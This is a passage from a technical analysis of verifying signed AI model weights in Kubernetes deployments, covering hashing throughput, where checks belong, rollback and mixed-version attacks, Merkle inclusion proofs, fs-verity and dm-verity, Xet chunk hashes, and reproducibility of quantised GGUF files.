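Let S be the model's size, B the rate at which the download arrives and reaches the disk, r the hashing rate, and D the rate at which the verifier can read the files back. The times are then approximately:

- during the download: max(S / B, S / r)
- after the download: S / B + max(S / D, S / r)

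If the verifier hashes the model while downloading it, the slower of the two steps determines the total time. If it waits until the download has finished, it has to read the whole model again.

Disk speed explains the measured times well. At 125 MiB/s, one pass over 140 GB takes about 1,070 seconds. The object store was on the same machine, so the disk apparently had to both read the original and write the copy. Those two passes would take about 2,140 seconds, and the measured download took 2,220 seconds. Checking afterwards needed a third pass, which took another 1,186 seconds.

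So the 53% figure depends on this arrangement. If the object store had been on another machine with a fast connection, the download would have used the local disk only once, and the second pass would have roughly doubled the time. Only the extra full read carries over to other systems.

The smaller artifacts fit into memory, so their second pass shows how fast the processor can hash. That pass took 13.3 seconds for 14 GB and 1.9 seconds for 2 GB, or about 1.05 GB/s in both cases. This is close to the 1.25 GB/s per core in Sigstore's early benchmark.

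One core therefore becomes the bottleneck when data arrives faster than about 1.05 GB/s, or 8.4 gigabits per second. The 2 GB test seems to have exceeded that rate. The download alone ran at about 1.4 GB/s, and hashing during the download raised the time from 1.4 to 2.3 seconds. Kliukovkin draws no conclusions from this test because its download times varied by more than the time hashing added, but the increase is in the direction the formula predicts. On a slower machine like Dhekne's, one core would become the bottleneck at about 2.6 gigabits per second.

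The next table applies the formulas to the 140 GB model, assuming 1.05 GB/s per core and storage at least as fast as the connection.

| Connection | Download alone | Hashing during it, one core | Hashing afterwards, one core | Cores needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 1,120 s | 1,120 s | 1,253 s | 1 |
| 10 Gbit/s | 112 s | 133 s | 245 s | 2 |
| 25 Gbit/s | 45 s | 133 s | 178 s | 3 |
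| 50 Gbit/s | 22 s | 133 s | 156 s | 6 |

CPU cores can divide the hashing by file or, for a single merged file, by chunk. Chunk digests also help when a download tool fetches several parts of one file at once and receives them out of order. GPU hashing is another option for very fast connections.

Hashing during the download checks the bytes that arrived, not the bytes on the disk. The digest will still match if the disk writes something incorrectly or someone changes the file afterwards.

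Kliukovkin notes that his test also leaves out the signature check, which adds time that doesn't grow with the model's size. That time is probably short, since Meiklejohn and colleagues needed only about 6 milliseconds on top of hashing.

### Where the check belongs

Kubernetes can accept or reject a pod at its admission stage, before the pod starts. Many companies already check the signatures on container images there. A program at this stage receives the pod's description but none of the model's bytes, so its approval is useful only if the description determines which bytes the pod will load.

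An OCI reference that contains a digest ensures that the files loaded are the ones that were checked. The admission program checks that a trusted signer has signed that digest, and the container software later rejects anything that doesn't match it. An address such as `s3://models/example-70b` doesn't provide this guarantee, because the owner of the storage can change the files behind it at any time. Even if the admission program looked up the current digest itself, the files could change before the download began.

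Kliukovkin therefore places the check at admission when the reference fixes the bytes, and otherwise in the component that downloads the model. The helper container and the attached volume need a check at admission, while `oci+fetch://` and ordinary files need one in the storage initialiser. `oci+fetch://` is easy to get wrong because its address looks like that of a container image, but admission programs do not recognise it as one.

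The rule seems right, but it has two practical limits. Current admission programs need extra configuration to find the reference of an attached volume. A company that packs a model into an image will also normally sign the image under its own name, so someone has to check the publisher's OMS signature before packing. OpenSSF points out that ordinary files don't need to be packed, because the OMS signature is detached.

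The rule also needs to cover models that are already on a disk. KServe's documentation lists existing Kubernetes volumes among its storage sources, and for these there may be no download to check. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes the model validation operator, a tool for this case. When a pod has a certain label, the operator adds an init container, which runs before the main program and checks the OMS signature on the attached volume. If the check fails, the pod does not start. Because the files are already in place, the check always requires reading them in full, like the second pass in Kliukovkin's test. Sigstore labels the operator alpha software, and at the time of the announcement it supported only one set of verification settings per namespace (a section of the cluster, often belonging to one team).

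KServe has merged only part of Kliukovkin's work, the method that attaches an image as a volume. This method relies on a feature that *KEP-4639* proposed and that became stable in Kubernetes 1.36. In July 2026, `oci+fetch://` was still under review, and the check of digests and signatures in the storage initialiser was a design proposal (RFC #5789). The first version of that check would cover only ordinary files and leave `oci+fetch://` for later.

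KServe does not seem to have announced a decision on either since then. The April release notes, *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026), mention neither attached images nor model signatures. However, KServe has merged a feature that decrypts models in the storage initialiser. Kliukovkin takes this as a sign that the project accepts this component as the place for security checks, which is plausible but does not guarantee that the proposal will succeed.

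### When the signature is missing

An attacker who controls the storage can delete `model.sig` and hope that the verifier accepts unsigned models. The remedy is to fail closed, which means refusing to start unless every check succeeds. Kliukovkin's proposal does this for every error, including when the verifier crashes or cannot reach the trust root, the set of keys from which the verifier's trust starts. It also has a warning mode that reports the problem but still starts the pod. Kliukovkin intends this mode as a temporary aid for companies whose existing models are unsigned, and states that it provides no protection.

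Failing closed gives the attacker an easy way to stop new pods from starting, but someone who controls the storage could delete the weights anyway. Ordinary faults are probably a bigger problem. If a network problem makes the trust root unreachable just as demand rises, the operator can't add machines. Keeping local copies of the signature file and the trusted keys avoids most such failures, but the operator then has to update those copies when the keys change.

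A model can also load unchecked because nobody requested the check. Sigstore's tool ignores pods that lack its label, and adding the label later has no effect until Kubernetes recreates the pod. An administrator therefore needs a second rule that rejects unlabelled model servers. Kliukovkin's design avoids this by setting a default for the whole cluster. A namespace can have its own setting, but only a cluster administrator can change it, so a team can't turn off its own checks.

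### An old version served as new

A hostile hub can also mount a rollback attack, in which it keeps serving version 1.0 of the 140 GB model, with its genuine signature, after version 1.1 has fixed a flaw.

An attacker could also substitute a different model from the same publisher. IBM signs its Granite models under one address, so a verifier that checks only the signer would accept any of them in place of another. Kliukovkin would therefore also check the model's name, and its version if the statement has one.

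Pinning the digest of the new statement stops both substitutions. The operator has to change the pin for every release and get the new digest from a source that the hub does not control. Pinning works badly with an `hf://` address that always points to the latest version, because each update by the publisher stops new pods from starting. Many operators would want this, since it prevents a model from changing without their approval.

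With current tools, some publishers can put the version in the signer's identity. Sigstore's example identity for a GitHub job ends with a Git tag, such as `@refs/tags/v1.1`. If the publisher runs the signing job under a new tag for each release, an operator who expects v1.1 will reject a signature from the v1.0 job. The operator still has to change a setting for each release, and the method fails if somebody can move tags in the publisher's repository. It also doesn't work for a publisher who signs everything from one email address.

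A third option is to remember the highest version accepted so far and reject anything lower. This needs no change for each release, but the model must have a signed version number, and the operator must store the record where an attacker can't reset it. Operators also need a safe way to override the rule, because they return to an old version when a new one works badly.

With any of these methods, the hub can still hide version 1.1 from an operator who has only ever seen 1.0. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, addresses this by having the publisher sign a short statement of which version is current. The statement soon expires, so a hub can't keep the old one valid by withholding the new one. The publisher has to issue a new statement every few days, even when the model hasn't changed, and an outage at the publisher can stop its users' servers. Kliukovkin leaves such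 freshness rules as an open question.

### Changes between check and use

The model server may read the weights from disk seconds or minutes after the check, so someone could replace a file that has already passed. The Intel Labs loader and Modelstamp have the same gap.

Kliukovkin's proposal reduces the gap by giving the model server read-only access to the files. The server then cannot change them, but another container in the same pod, or an administrator who can run commands inside the pod, may still be able to. The proposal assumes that both are trustworthy. This is reasonable for a pod with only the operator's own containers, and the remedy requires almost no extra work.

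A stronger remedy is to read each file only once. The loader copies a 4.7 GB weight file into memory, hashes that copy and, if the digest matches, takes the tensors from it. An attacker who changes the file on disk afterwards can't alter those tensors. This method requires up to 4.7 GB of extra memory for each file that the loader handles at the same time. It also requires a modified loader, since the usual safetensors loader reads directly from the disk through memory mapping. A merged 140 GB file would need chunk digests, because otherwise the loader would have to hold the whole file in memory before it could verify any of it.

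An operator can also check the files repeatedly while the model runs. Sigstore's tool has a prototype of this, according to Kliukovkin. Each pass reads all 140 GB, which takes about 20 seconds from a fast local drive but 18 minutes from the disk in his test. The reads also compete with other programs for the disk. A pass can detect a change only after it has happened. If the server loaded the altered weights and the attacker then put the original file back, the next pass would find nothing wrong.

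### Restarts that skip the check

When a model server crashes, Kubernetes often restarts only its container. Init containers do not run again, so neither the storage initialiser nor Sigstore's tool repeats its check, and the server reloads whatever files are now on the pod's volume. An attacker who has changed a file may be able to force this reload by crashing the server, for example with a request that uses up its memory.

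The operator could replace the whole pod after every crash. This repeats the check, but with ordinary files it also repeats the download. In Kliukovkin's test, a new start with the 140 GB artifact took 40.7 minutes that way. Hashing the files in the server's startup script needs only one full read per restart. A loader that hashes each file as it reads it avoids this extra read, since it has to read the weights anyway, and also closes the gap between check and use.

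New pods start much faster when the model image is already on the machine, and the same test then took 11.7 seconds. That time can't include another check of the contents, because the disk needed about 18 minutes to read 140 GB. The container software compared the image with its digest when it first fetched it, and every later start depends on nobody having changed the stored copy. This is acceptable if only the container software and the machine's administrators can write to that storage. An operator who doesn't want to rely on that has to hash the files again, which on a disk this slow would use up almost half of the time saved.

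Some operators may want to record that a model has passed so they can skip later checks. Kliukovkin insists on filing such a record under the digest of the contents, never under the address, because the address may later point to different files. The record doesn't show whether the files on disk have changed since the check, so operators can skip later checks only if the files are stored where untrusted programs can't change them, such as in the container software's store.

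## Checking only the part a machine needs

Each of the eight machines in the example uses only about 17.5 GB of weights, but the checks described so far read all 140 GB. A machine can check less if it can verify the bytes it reads against something the publisher signed. Per-file digests are sometimes enough, depending on how the operator divides the model.

### Whole layers or an eighth of every tensor

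The model has 80 layers, which process a text one after another. The simplest division gives each of the eight machines ten whole layers. Publishers normally store the layers in order, so each machine only has to check four or five neighbouring weight files against the manifest. If a file contains layers for two machines, both have to hash it. This can happen at each of the seven borders between machines, so the group hashes at most 37 files, or about 174 GB.

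With this division, each request moves from machine to machine. Operators who want faster answers often split the large tensors instead, so that all eight machines work on every layer together. Each machine then needs an eighth of almost every tensor, and those tensors are spread over all 30 files. With per-file digests, every machine must hash all 140 GB, so the eight machines hash 1.12 TB to use 140 GB. If they share network storage that delivers 1 GB/s in total, reading takes almost 19 minutes instead of 2 minutes and 20 seconds.

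A machine that loads only an eighth of a tensor can't verify it with tensor digests, such as Sentry's per-layer digests, because each digest covers a whole tensor. Spoczynski and Melara propose checks on individual layers, model components and full models, but these units are also too large.

The machines can avoid the problem by sharing the work. Each one reads about four whole files, checks them and sends the others the parts they need. This works with an ordinary OMS signature, and the group reads every byte only once. Each machine has to trust the other seven, but that adds little risk, because all eight contribute to every answer, so an intruder on one of them could spoil the answers anyway. The operator needs a loader that works this way. A machine that instead reads only the parts it needs directly from storage needs digests of smaller pieces.

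### Inclusion proofs

An inclusion proof lets a machine check one chunk against a root digest without reading the other chunks. In the four-chunk tree from the section on hashing, L₁ to L₄ are the chunk digests, P₁ and P₂ are their parents, and R is the root digest. Suppose a machine has read c₃ and knows the signed R. The proof for c₃ consists of L₄ and P₁. The machine computes:

1. L₃ = H(00 ‖ c₃)
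2. P₂ = H(01 ‖ L₃ ‖ L₄)
3. R′ = H(01 ‖ P₁ ‖ P₂)

It accepts the chunk if R′ = R.

The proof can come from an untrusted hub, because getting a false chunk accepted would require a hash collision. If an attacker sends a false chunk with made-up siblings and the machine still computes R, the final hash in the attacker's proof has the same output as the final hash in the publisher's tree. Either their inputs differ, which is a collision, or they are the same, so the attacker's P₂ equals the real one and the same reasoning applies one level down. If no collision appears higher up, the false chunk and c₃ have the same digest, which is a collision.

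The machine also has to know the chunk's position, because the order of the two digests matters in each step. Counting from zero, c₃ is chunk number 2, or 10 in binary. The last digit, 0, means that L₃ goes to the left of its sibling, and the first digit, 1, means that P₂ goes to the right. The machine must work out the chunk number itself from the byte range it requested. If it accepts a number from the hub, the hub can send a different chunk with a valid proof. An attacker could use this to swap parts of a tensor.

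Splitting the 140 GB of weights into chunks of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes) gives about 133,500 leaves. This is slightly more than 2¹⁷, so the tree has 18 levels above the leaves, and a proof contains at most 18 digests, or 576 bytes.

A machine that reads many chunks can download less data by fetching the complete list of leaf digests instead of a separate proof for each chunk. A 17.5 GB share consists of at least 16,700 chunks, whose proofs would take up 9.6 MB, while the list is only about 4.3 MB. The list is smaller for any machine that reads more than about 7,400 chunks. The machine computes the root from the list once, compares it with the signed root and then looks up each chunk's digest. Proofs are better for a program that fetches a single tensor to inspect it. If the tensor's chunks are adjacent, they can share one proof of about 1 KB, because the program needs sibling digests only at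 the two ends of the range.

### Choosing the chunk size

A machine's share of a tensor rarely starts and ends on chunk boundaries, so the machine has to read some data outside its share to check the chunks at either end. For a contiguous range of L bytes and chunks of b bytes, it reads about L + b bytes on average. If the share is an eighth of a 128 MiB tensor, or 16 MiB, 1 MiB chunks add about 6% to the amount read.

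But many shares are not contiguous. A weight file stores a tensor row by row. For about two thirds of this model's weights, loaders normally assign complete rows to each machine. For the other third, each machine needs certain columns, which means a short piece of every row. In the largest of these tensors, each machine needs 7,168 of the 57,344 bytes in a row. A 1 MiB chunk contains about 18 rows, so it always includes bytes for all eight machines, and each machine has to read this entire third of the model.

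The table gives estimates for the usual way of splitting a Llama model.

| Chunk size | Number of chunks | List of all chunk digests | One proof | Each machine reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 150 | 5 KB | 256 bytes | almost 140 GB |
| 1 MiB | 133,500 | 4.3 MB | 576 bytes | 60 GB |
| 64 KiB | 2.1 million | 68 MB | 704 bytes | 60 GB |
| 4 KiB | 34 million | 1.1 GB | 832 bytes | 23 GB |

With 1 MiB chunks, the group reads about 480 GB, less than half of the 1.12 TB but still more than three times the model's size. Shrinking the chunks to 64 KiB saves almost nothing, because they are still longer than a row. Chunks of 4 KiB save much more, but each machine would have to read about 1.3 million separate pieces of rows. Network storage handles so many small reads badly, so reading 60 GB in large pieces may well be faster. None of these sizes helps a loader that reads whole tensors and throws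 away seven eighths of each.

Chunks can also straddle tensor boundaries, because safetensors places the tensors one directly after another. The machine hashes the whole chunk and discards the bytes it doesn't need. The signer could instead start a new chunk at each tensor, but the signing program would then have to parse every weight format, whereas fixed-size chunks work with any file.

The machine must also check the header of each safetensors file, because an attacker could swap tensor names in it and every chunk of weights would still pass. With 1 MiB chunks, each header fits in the first chunk of its file, so checking all 30 headers means reading only 30 MiB.

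### Chunk lists in an OMS manifest

OMS can already list chunks, and the signed manifest then serves as the leaf list. The machine checks the signature on the manifest, picks the entries for the chunks it needs and hashes only those. With the default 1 GB chunks, a machine that loads ten whole layers from a merged 140 GB file needs to hash only about 19 chunks. A machine that needs an eighth of every tensor saves almost nothing unless the publisher chooses much smaller chunks, which increase the manifest's size to tens of megabytes.

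The signing library's normal verification treats missing files as a failure, so a machine that has downloaded only part of the model can't use that verification. The operator needs a program that reads the signed list and checks only selected entries.

### BLAKE3 verified streaming

The ordinary BLAKE3 digest of a file is the root of a hash tree over 1,024-byte chunks, so a sender can prove that any part of the file matches that digest. Bao, a program by one of BLAKE3's designers, does this in four steps.

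1. The receiver gets the file's 32-byte digest from a source it trusts, such as a signed manifest.
2. The sender transmits the top parent, which consists of the digests of its two children. The receiver hashes these 64 bytes and compares the result with the file's digest.
3. The sender transmits the parents on the way down to the requested range. The receiver compares each one with the digest it has already accepted from the level above, and the sender leaves out all branches that lie outside the range.
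4. The chunks arrive, and the receiver hashes each one before passing it on to the loader.

The receiver can reject false data after at most 1,024 bytes, instead of at the end of a 4.7 GB download. The parent nodes in the hash tree add 64 bytes per chunk, or about 6%. Other programs store parent nodes only for groups of 16 chunks. For the 140 GB model, this reduces the stored tree from 8.75 GB to about 550 MB without changing the file digests.

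If a publisher signs a model with the OMS library's BLAKE3 option, no further signature is needed to verify part of a file. Anyone with a complete copy can compute the hash tree later, and verifiers don't have to trust that person, because a wrong tree would not match the signed digest. But the library itself hashes whole files, and no model-signing tool appears to offer byte-range checks. The library also defaults to SHA-256, which doesn't produce a tree when it hashes a whole file.

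### fs-verity

fs-verity is a feature of Linux that checks a file on the local disk whenever a program reads it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity*, it supports the ext4, f2fs and btrfs filesystems and works as follows.

1. A program turns on fs-verity for a file. The filesystem reads the whole file, hashes it in blocks of usually 4,096 bytes and builds a Merkle tree in which each parent covers up to 128 digests.
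2. The filesystem stores the tree and makes the file's contents read-only.
3. Programs can request the fs-verity digest, which covers the root of the tree, the file's size and a few settings. The kernel returns it in the same short time for a file of any size.
4. When the kernel reads a block from the disk into memory, it checks the block against the tree. If the block doesn't match, the read fails.

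The trees for the example model take up about 1.1 GB. Sequential reads are faster than scattered ones because a tree block that the kernel has just checked usually covers the next data block too.

fs-verity is a good solution to the restart problem from the previous section. A startup script can compare the digests of all 42 files almost instantly, where a new hash of the contents took 18 minutes on Kliukovkin's disk. It also catches changes that somebody makes on the disk after the script has run, because each block is checked again when the kernel reads it back from the disk.

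It does not help with the first start, because the kernel does not accept a ready-made tree. Each machine needs a complete copy of every file and has to hash it once, so with eight separate disks the group still hashes 1.12 TB. Direct I/O, which lets a program bypass the kernel's file cache, also stops working, and the kernel reads through the cache instead without reporting an error. Loaders that rely on direct I/O to move weights quickly to the GPU may slow down.

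Since version 5.12, Linux has let a server read the tree and send it to clients that do not trust the server, so not every machine needs a full copy. One storage machine could hold the 140 GB model, and the other eight could request blocks along with the digests needed to check them, though someone would have to write the client program.

A publisher's OMS signature does not cover fs-verity's hash trees, because an fs-verity digest differs from the SHA-256 digest of the same file. Publishers could compute fs-verity digests on any computer and sign them as an additional list, but the OMS library has no option for this. For now, the operator has to link the signature to the fs-verity digests. The safe order is to turn on fs-verity, check the files against `model.sig`, and then record the fs-verity digests in a list that the operator protects. If the operator checked the files first, somebody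 could change one before fs-verity made it read-only.

The kernel can also check a signature on the digest by itself. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this feature should be used with great care, and checking signatures in an ordinary program is more flexible. The feature doesn't ensure that a file has fs-verity turned on, so an attacker could replace a protected file with an unprotected one. It also uses the same set of keys for every file, and the kernel ignores certificate validity periods. fs-verity doesn't protect file names, so someone with write access to the folder can still rename or delete weight files. The startup script therefore has to check the digest at each path.

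### dm-verity

dm-verity applies the same idea to a whole disk, partition or disk image. The publisher or operator puts the model into a read-only image, and a tool called `veritysetup` computes a hash tree and prints the root. Unlike an fs-verity tree, this one can travel with the data. A machine attaches the image, gives the kernel the root and starts reading immediately. The kernel checks each block on its way up to the root and makes the read fail if anything differs.

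The eight machines could all attach the same image over the network, and each would read and check only the blocks it used. The tree covers the whole filesystem, including file names and folders, so an attacker can't add, remove or rename files in the image.

Checking any block depends on the root hash. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* states that the caller has to trust this hash from the outset, since nothing above it proves its authenticity. The kernel can require the root hash to be signed with a key it already trusts, so a publisher's signature could cover every block. But the publisher would have to distribute the model as a disk image, and the root hash would not match the digests that hubs display. An operator can instead build the image after checking the OMS signature, but the machines then rely on the operator's root hash rather than the publisher's. The model-signing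 tools don't appear to support either arrangement.

Two settings weaken the protection. `ignore_corruption` logs a bad block but still passes it to the program. `check_at_most_once` checks each data block only on the first read, which saves time but misses changes that someone makes while the machine is running.

### Chunk hashes in Hugging Face's Xet storage

The Hugging Face hub already hashes large files in chunks. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the company acquired XetHub in August 2024 to replace git-lfs. The Xet storage system cuts files into chunks so that it can store identical data only once. Denis (2026) describes the format in detail in *XET*, a draft specification that has not become a standard.

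Xet splits files at points determined by their content. It calculates a rolling value from the most recent bytes and ends a chunk when 16 particular bits of that value are zero. Chunks are between 8 and 128 KiB, with a target of 64 KiB. *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) explains that, unlike with fixed-size chunks, the system still recognises the unchanged data after someone inserts or deletes a few bytes. With fixed-size chunks, one extra space in a safetensors header would shift everything after it and change almost every digest in the file.

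Xet computes a BLAKE3 digest of each chunk and joins the digests in a tree. Each parent has two to nine children and includes each child's digest and size. Xet uses different keys for chunks and parents, which serve the same purpose as the prefixes 00 and 01. It then hashes the root once more to get the file hash.

The tree would be suitable for inclusion proofs. The sizes are particularly useful, since a verifier can add them up to confirm where in the file a chunk of variable length begins. But a client that downloads part of a file does not get a proof:

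1. It requests the file from the hub and reads the Xet file hash from Hugging Face's `X-Xet-Hash` response header.
2. It asks the storage service for the byte range it wants.
3. The service returns a list of storage containers, the positions of the relevant chunks in them and web addresses for the download.
4. The client downloads the chunks, unpacks them and cuts off the bytes outside its range.

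The answer in step 3 contains none of the sibling digests that connect the chunks to the file hash, so the client can hash a chunk it has received but has no trustworthy value to compare the hash with. A client that downloads the complete file can rebuild the tree, but Denis only recommends checking the hashes.

The publisher's signature does not cover the Xet tree either, because the Xet hash comes from the hub and not from the signed manifest. A hostile hub could send a false file with a matching Xet hash. A publisher could fix this by signing the Xet hashes, but Hugging Face would then have to include sibling digests in its responses so that clients could check part of a file. When clients search for duplicate data, the service hides the digests of chunks they don't already have to protect private files, but public models would not need this protection.

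The table compares the mechanisms for a machine that starts with none of the model on its disk.

| Mechanism | What must the machine read at first? | Does the publisher's signature reach the root? | Do model-signing tools use it for partial checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS chunk list | The chunks it needs | Yes, the manifest is signed | No, but they can create the list |
| BLAKE3 | The chunks it needs | Yes, if the publisher signed BLAKE3 digests | No, but they can sign the digest |
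| fs-verity | Every file in full | Only if the publisher signs fs-verity digests | Apparently not |
| dm-verity | The blocks it needs | Only if the publisher signs a disk image | Apparently not |
| Xet | The chunks it needs | No | Apparently not |

### What a partial check leaves open

A valid inclusion proof shows that one chunk belongs at one position in the signed model, but it doesn't verify chunks the machine did not read. If an attacker alters a chunk that only one of eight machines uses, the other seven will still pass their checks. The operator should therefore let the group answer requests only after all eight machines have reported success.

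fs-verity and dm-verity check a block when a program first needs it, which may be long after startup. If a server loads rarely used weights only on demand, it could answer customers for hours before it reaches an altered block. The read then fails and probably stops the server. An operator who wants to find such problems in advance has to read all the necessary weights during startup.

Proofs for chunks also can't show that a file is missing or that somebody has added one. If an attacker deletes the prompt template, every weight chunk still passes. Every machine should therefore have the complete signed list of paths and check the dozen small files, including the configuration files and tokeniser, in full, which takes one core about 16 milliseconds. The machine should also load only files on the list, as the strict check on a whole folder requires.

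### Parts from two signed versions

Suppose the publisher has signed versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the model, and version 1.1 fixes a flaw. A hostile hub sends version 1.0 to four of the machines and version 1.1 to the other four. Each machine finds a valid signature from the publisher, and every chunk matches its manifest. But together the machines run a mix of the two versions, which nobody signed.

The operator may not notice, because both versions have the same tensors with the same shapes and the model loads normally. If the publisher made version 1.1 by fine-tuning version 1.0, a mixture of the two may still produce fluent text but could lack part of the fix. Versions can also get mixed by accident when a machine restarts during an update and fetches the newest version while the others still run the old one.

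To avoid mixing versions, eight machines that each load a share of a model must all check their shares against the same root digest. One program checks the publisher's signature, identity and version once, before the group starts. It then sends the machines the digest of the accepted manifest along with their instructions, and they refuse any other manifest. A replacement machine must receive the digest its group already uses, even if a newer version exists.

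For OMS, this should be the digest of the complete signed statement, because the statement's root digest doesn't cover file names. The operator must also protect the message that carries the digest, since an attacker who could change it for four machines could create the same mixture.

### Random samples

A machine could save still more time by checking a random selection of chunks. Let N be the number of chunks, m the number that someone has altered and k the number the machine checks. Each check misses the altered chunks with a probability of about 1 − m/N, so the chance of finding at least one is approximately

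P = 1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

Liu and Tsai state this bound in their study of quantised models and emphasise that the required sample size grows in proportion to N/m. For the example model with 1 MiB chunks, a 99% chance of detection requires the following sample sizes.

| Altered chunks | Chunks to check | Data to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1,335 (1%) | 458 | 0.5 GB |
| 133 (0.1%) | 4,540 | 4.8 GB |
| 10 | 49,300 | 52 GB |
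| 1 | 132,200 | 139 GB |

If only one chunk is altered, a sample of 1% finds it 1% of the time.

Sampling a handful of chunks will almost certainly reveal a large accident, such as a half-missing download or a copy of the wrong version. It also catches an attacker who has fine-tuned the whole model, because that changes nearly every chunk. But an attacker who expects sampling can make a smaller change. Swapping the rows for "yes" and "no" in the output tensor alters two to four chunks, and a 1% sample would miss this at least 96% of the time.

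If the machine checks its sample in a separate pass, an attacker who controls the storage can send genuine chunks during the check and false ones when the model loads, even if the machine picks the chunks at random.

Sampling also saves little at startup, because the machine has to read its weights anyway and 16 cores can hash a 17.5 GB share in about a second while it loads. Samples are more useful for stored copies that won't be loaded soon, such as an archive of old models. If eight machines each check a random 1% of a shared copy every day, they have a 91% chance of finding a single damaged chunk within 30 days. If they instead divide the copy between them and check it in order at the same rate, they are certain to find the chunk within 13 days. Either method is adequate for slow decay on a disk, but when the concern is tampering, a machine should check every chunk it loads.

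## Keeping the link when the model is converted, quantised or fine-tuned

Suppose an operator repacks the 140 GB model into 15 weight files instead of 30. The weights don't change, but the folder no longer verifies against the publisher's signature. Fifteen files that the manifest doesn't list have replaced the 30 signed weight files, and the weight index has changed. Only the other 11 small files still match their digests.

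### Tensor digests

A tensor digest covers only the contents of one tensor, so splitting or merging files does not change it. The example model's 723 tensor digests take up 23 KB. Computing them is fast because the largest tensor is only about 2.1 GB and many cores can work on different tensors at once.

A related problem is that correcting one setting in a GGUF file changes the digest of the whole file. llama.cpp's *llama-gguf-hash* describes a tool that the project's developers wrote for this problem. It prints a digest for each tensor and one for all the tensor data together. If the combined digest differs, the individual ones show which tensor changed. Debian's *llama-gguf-hash* (2026), a manual page from May, lists the same options. The tool does not sign anything, and its default hash function, xxh64, is fast but does not protect against an attacker. Users who need that protection have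 to choose SHA-256 and sign the output themselves.

These digests also cover less than they should. llama.cpp's *gguf-hash.cpp* hashes only a tensor's raw bytes and prints the tensor's name beside the digest, but not its number type or shape. In a 16-bit GGUF version of the example model, an attacker could change a tensor's type in the header from BF16 to F16. Both formats use two bytes per number but encode values differently, so the bytes for 0.01 in BF16 represent about 1.04 in F16. The digest would stay the same even though almost every weight in the tensor had changed.

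A signed tensor digest therefore has to fix more than the raw bytes:

- The name, because an attacker could otherwise swap a layer's key and value tensors.
- The number type, because of the BF16 attack.
- The shape, because the same 12 numbers can form three rows of four or four rows of three.
- The byte order, because some computers store the two bytes of a number the other way round, which would give the same weights two different digests.

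One suitable rule is T = H(name ‖ type ‖ shape ‖ data), with each part preceded by its length and all numbers in one agreed byte order. Alternatively, the name can be stored beside the digest instead of being hashed, as long as the signature covers both.

llama.cpp's combined digest joins the tensors' raw bytes in file order and leaves out the names, so it does not change if someone swaps two names. It does change if someone harmlessly stores the tensors in a different order. Another tool, `gguf-checksum`, avoids the second problem by sorting the fields before hashing them, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GGUF Tools*.

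Tensor digests do not cover the configuration, tokeniser, prompt template or code, which still need file digests. The verifier must also reject any tensor missing from the signed list. To find the tensors, it has to parse the header of an unverified file, and an attacker could exploit a bug in the parser before the check is complete. A file digest avoids this risk because the verifier can compute it without parsing the file.

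OMS lists files and chunks, not tensors, but a publisher can write the tensor digests to a small file and add it to the folder before signing. Someone with a re-split copy would then check the signature on the original statement, check the tensor list against its signed digest, and hash the tensors to compare them with the list. As with other partial checks, they would need a separate program.

### Converting to another format

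Converting the model to GGUF changes more than the split, even if the weights stay at 16 bits. llama.cpp's converter renames the tensors, so `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight` becomes `blk.0.attn_q.weight`. In Llama models it also reorders the rows of the query and key tensors, 160 in all, and stores 161 small tensors at 32 bits, so only 402 of the 723 tensors keep the same bytes. The weight values are unchanged, but a verifier needs to know the converter's rules to confirm that.

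The simplest check is to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai did this for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They ran the named version of the converter on the developer's original files, on a different machine, and exactly reproduced the 16-bit GGUF file that a third party had published. A newer version of the converter produced the same tensor data but different metadata. Because they tested only one model, the result shows that such a check can work, but not how often it would.

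### What a signature on a quantised file proves

Quantisation changes the numbers, so no digest of the original weights can match the result. Many GGUF formats divide each tensor into small blocks and store a short code for each weight and a scale for each block. In a simplified example with a scale of 0.02, the weight 0.047 becomes code 2, which decodes to 0.04.

The person who quantises a model is usually not its publisher. The quantiser's signature on the 40 GB version of the example model proves who made it, but it would be just as valid if they had planted a backdoor during quantisation. The publisher's signature can't rule out a backdoor either, because it covers only the original weights.

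To link a quantised model to its signed original, someone has to quantise the original again in the same way and compare the digests. Software projects call this a reproducible build. Liu and Tsai cite a figure that more than 96% of packages in one version of the Debian operating system rebuild to identical bytes. They wanted to know how close popular GGUF files come to this.

### The census of 198 repositories

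In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that contained no GGUF weights. For each of the other 198, they read the header of one representative file and checked whether it recorded the source weights, the version of the quantisation program, any calibration data, and the program's build environment.

None of the 198 recorded enough to re-derive the file under this protocol. This was partly inevitable because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. Of these, 19 named the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, processor architecture or relevant floating-point setting.

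The sources were easier to find. The full-precision weights and any calibration data were available for 148 repositories (74.7%). This is an upper estimate because it counts the declared base model as the source, even though a fine-tuned model's weights differ from its base's. The number falls to 111 if the repository itself must contain a full-precision GGUF file.

Some of these files can be reproduced despite the score of 0 out of 198. The protocol requires a written record, but a verifier can also guess the environment, try it and check whether the digests match. Liu and Tsai reproduced at least three of the 198 representative files this way and did not try most of the others.

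### The trial on eight files

For the trial, Liu and Tsai chose four repositories by one publisher who discloses more than most, providing the full-precision GGUF file and the calibration data and naming the llama.cpp release. The repositories contain versions of Qwen models with 0.8 to 7 billion parameters. The trial used two files from each repository, one at about four bits per weight (Q4_K_M) and one at about eight (Q8_0).

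The table shows how many tensors matched exactly. "Card" means using only the information on the model card and the files it points to.

| File | Tensors | Card, x86 | Card and recipe, x86 | Card, recipe and compiler setting, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
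| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
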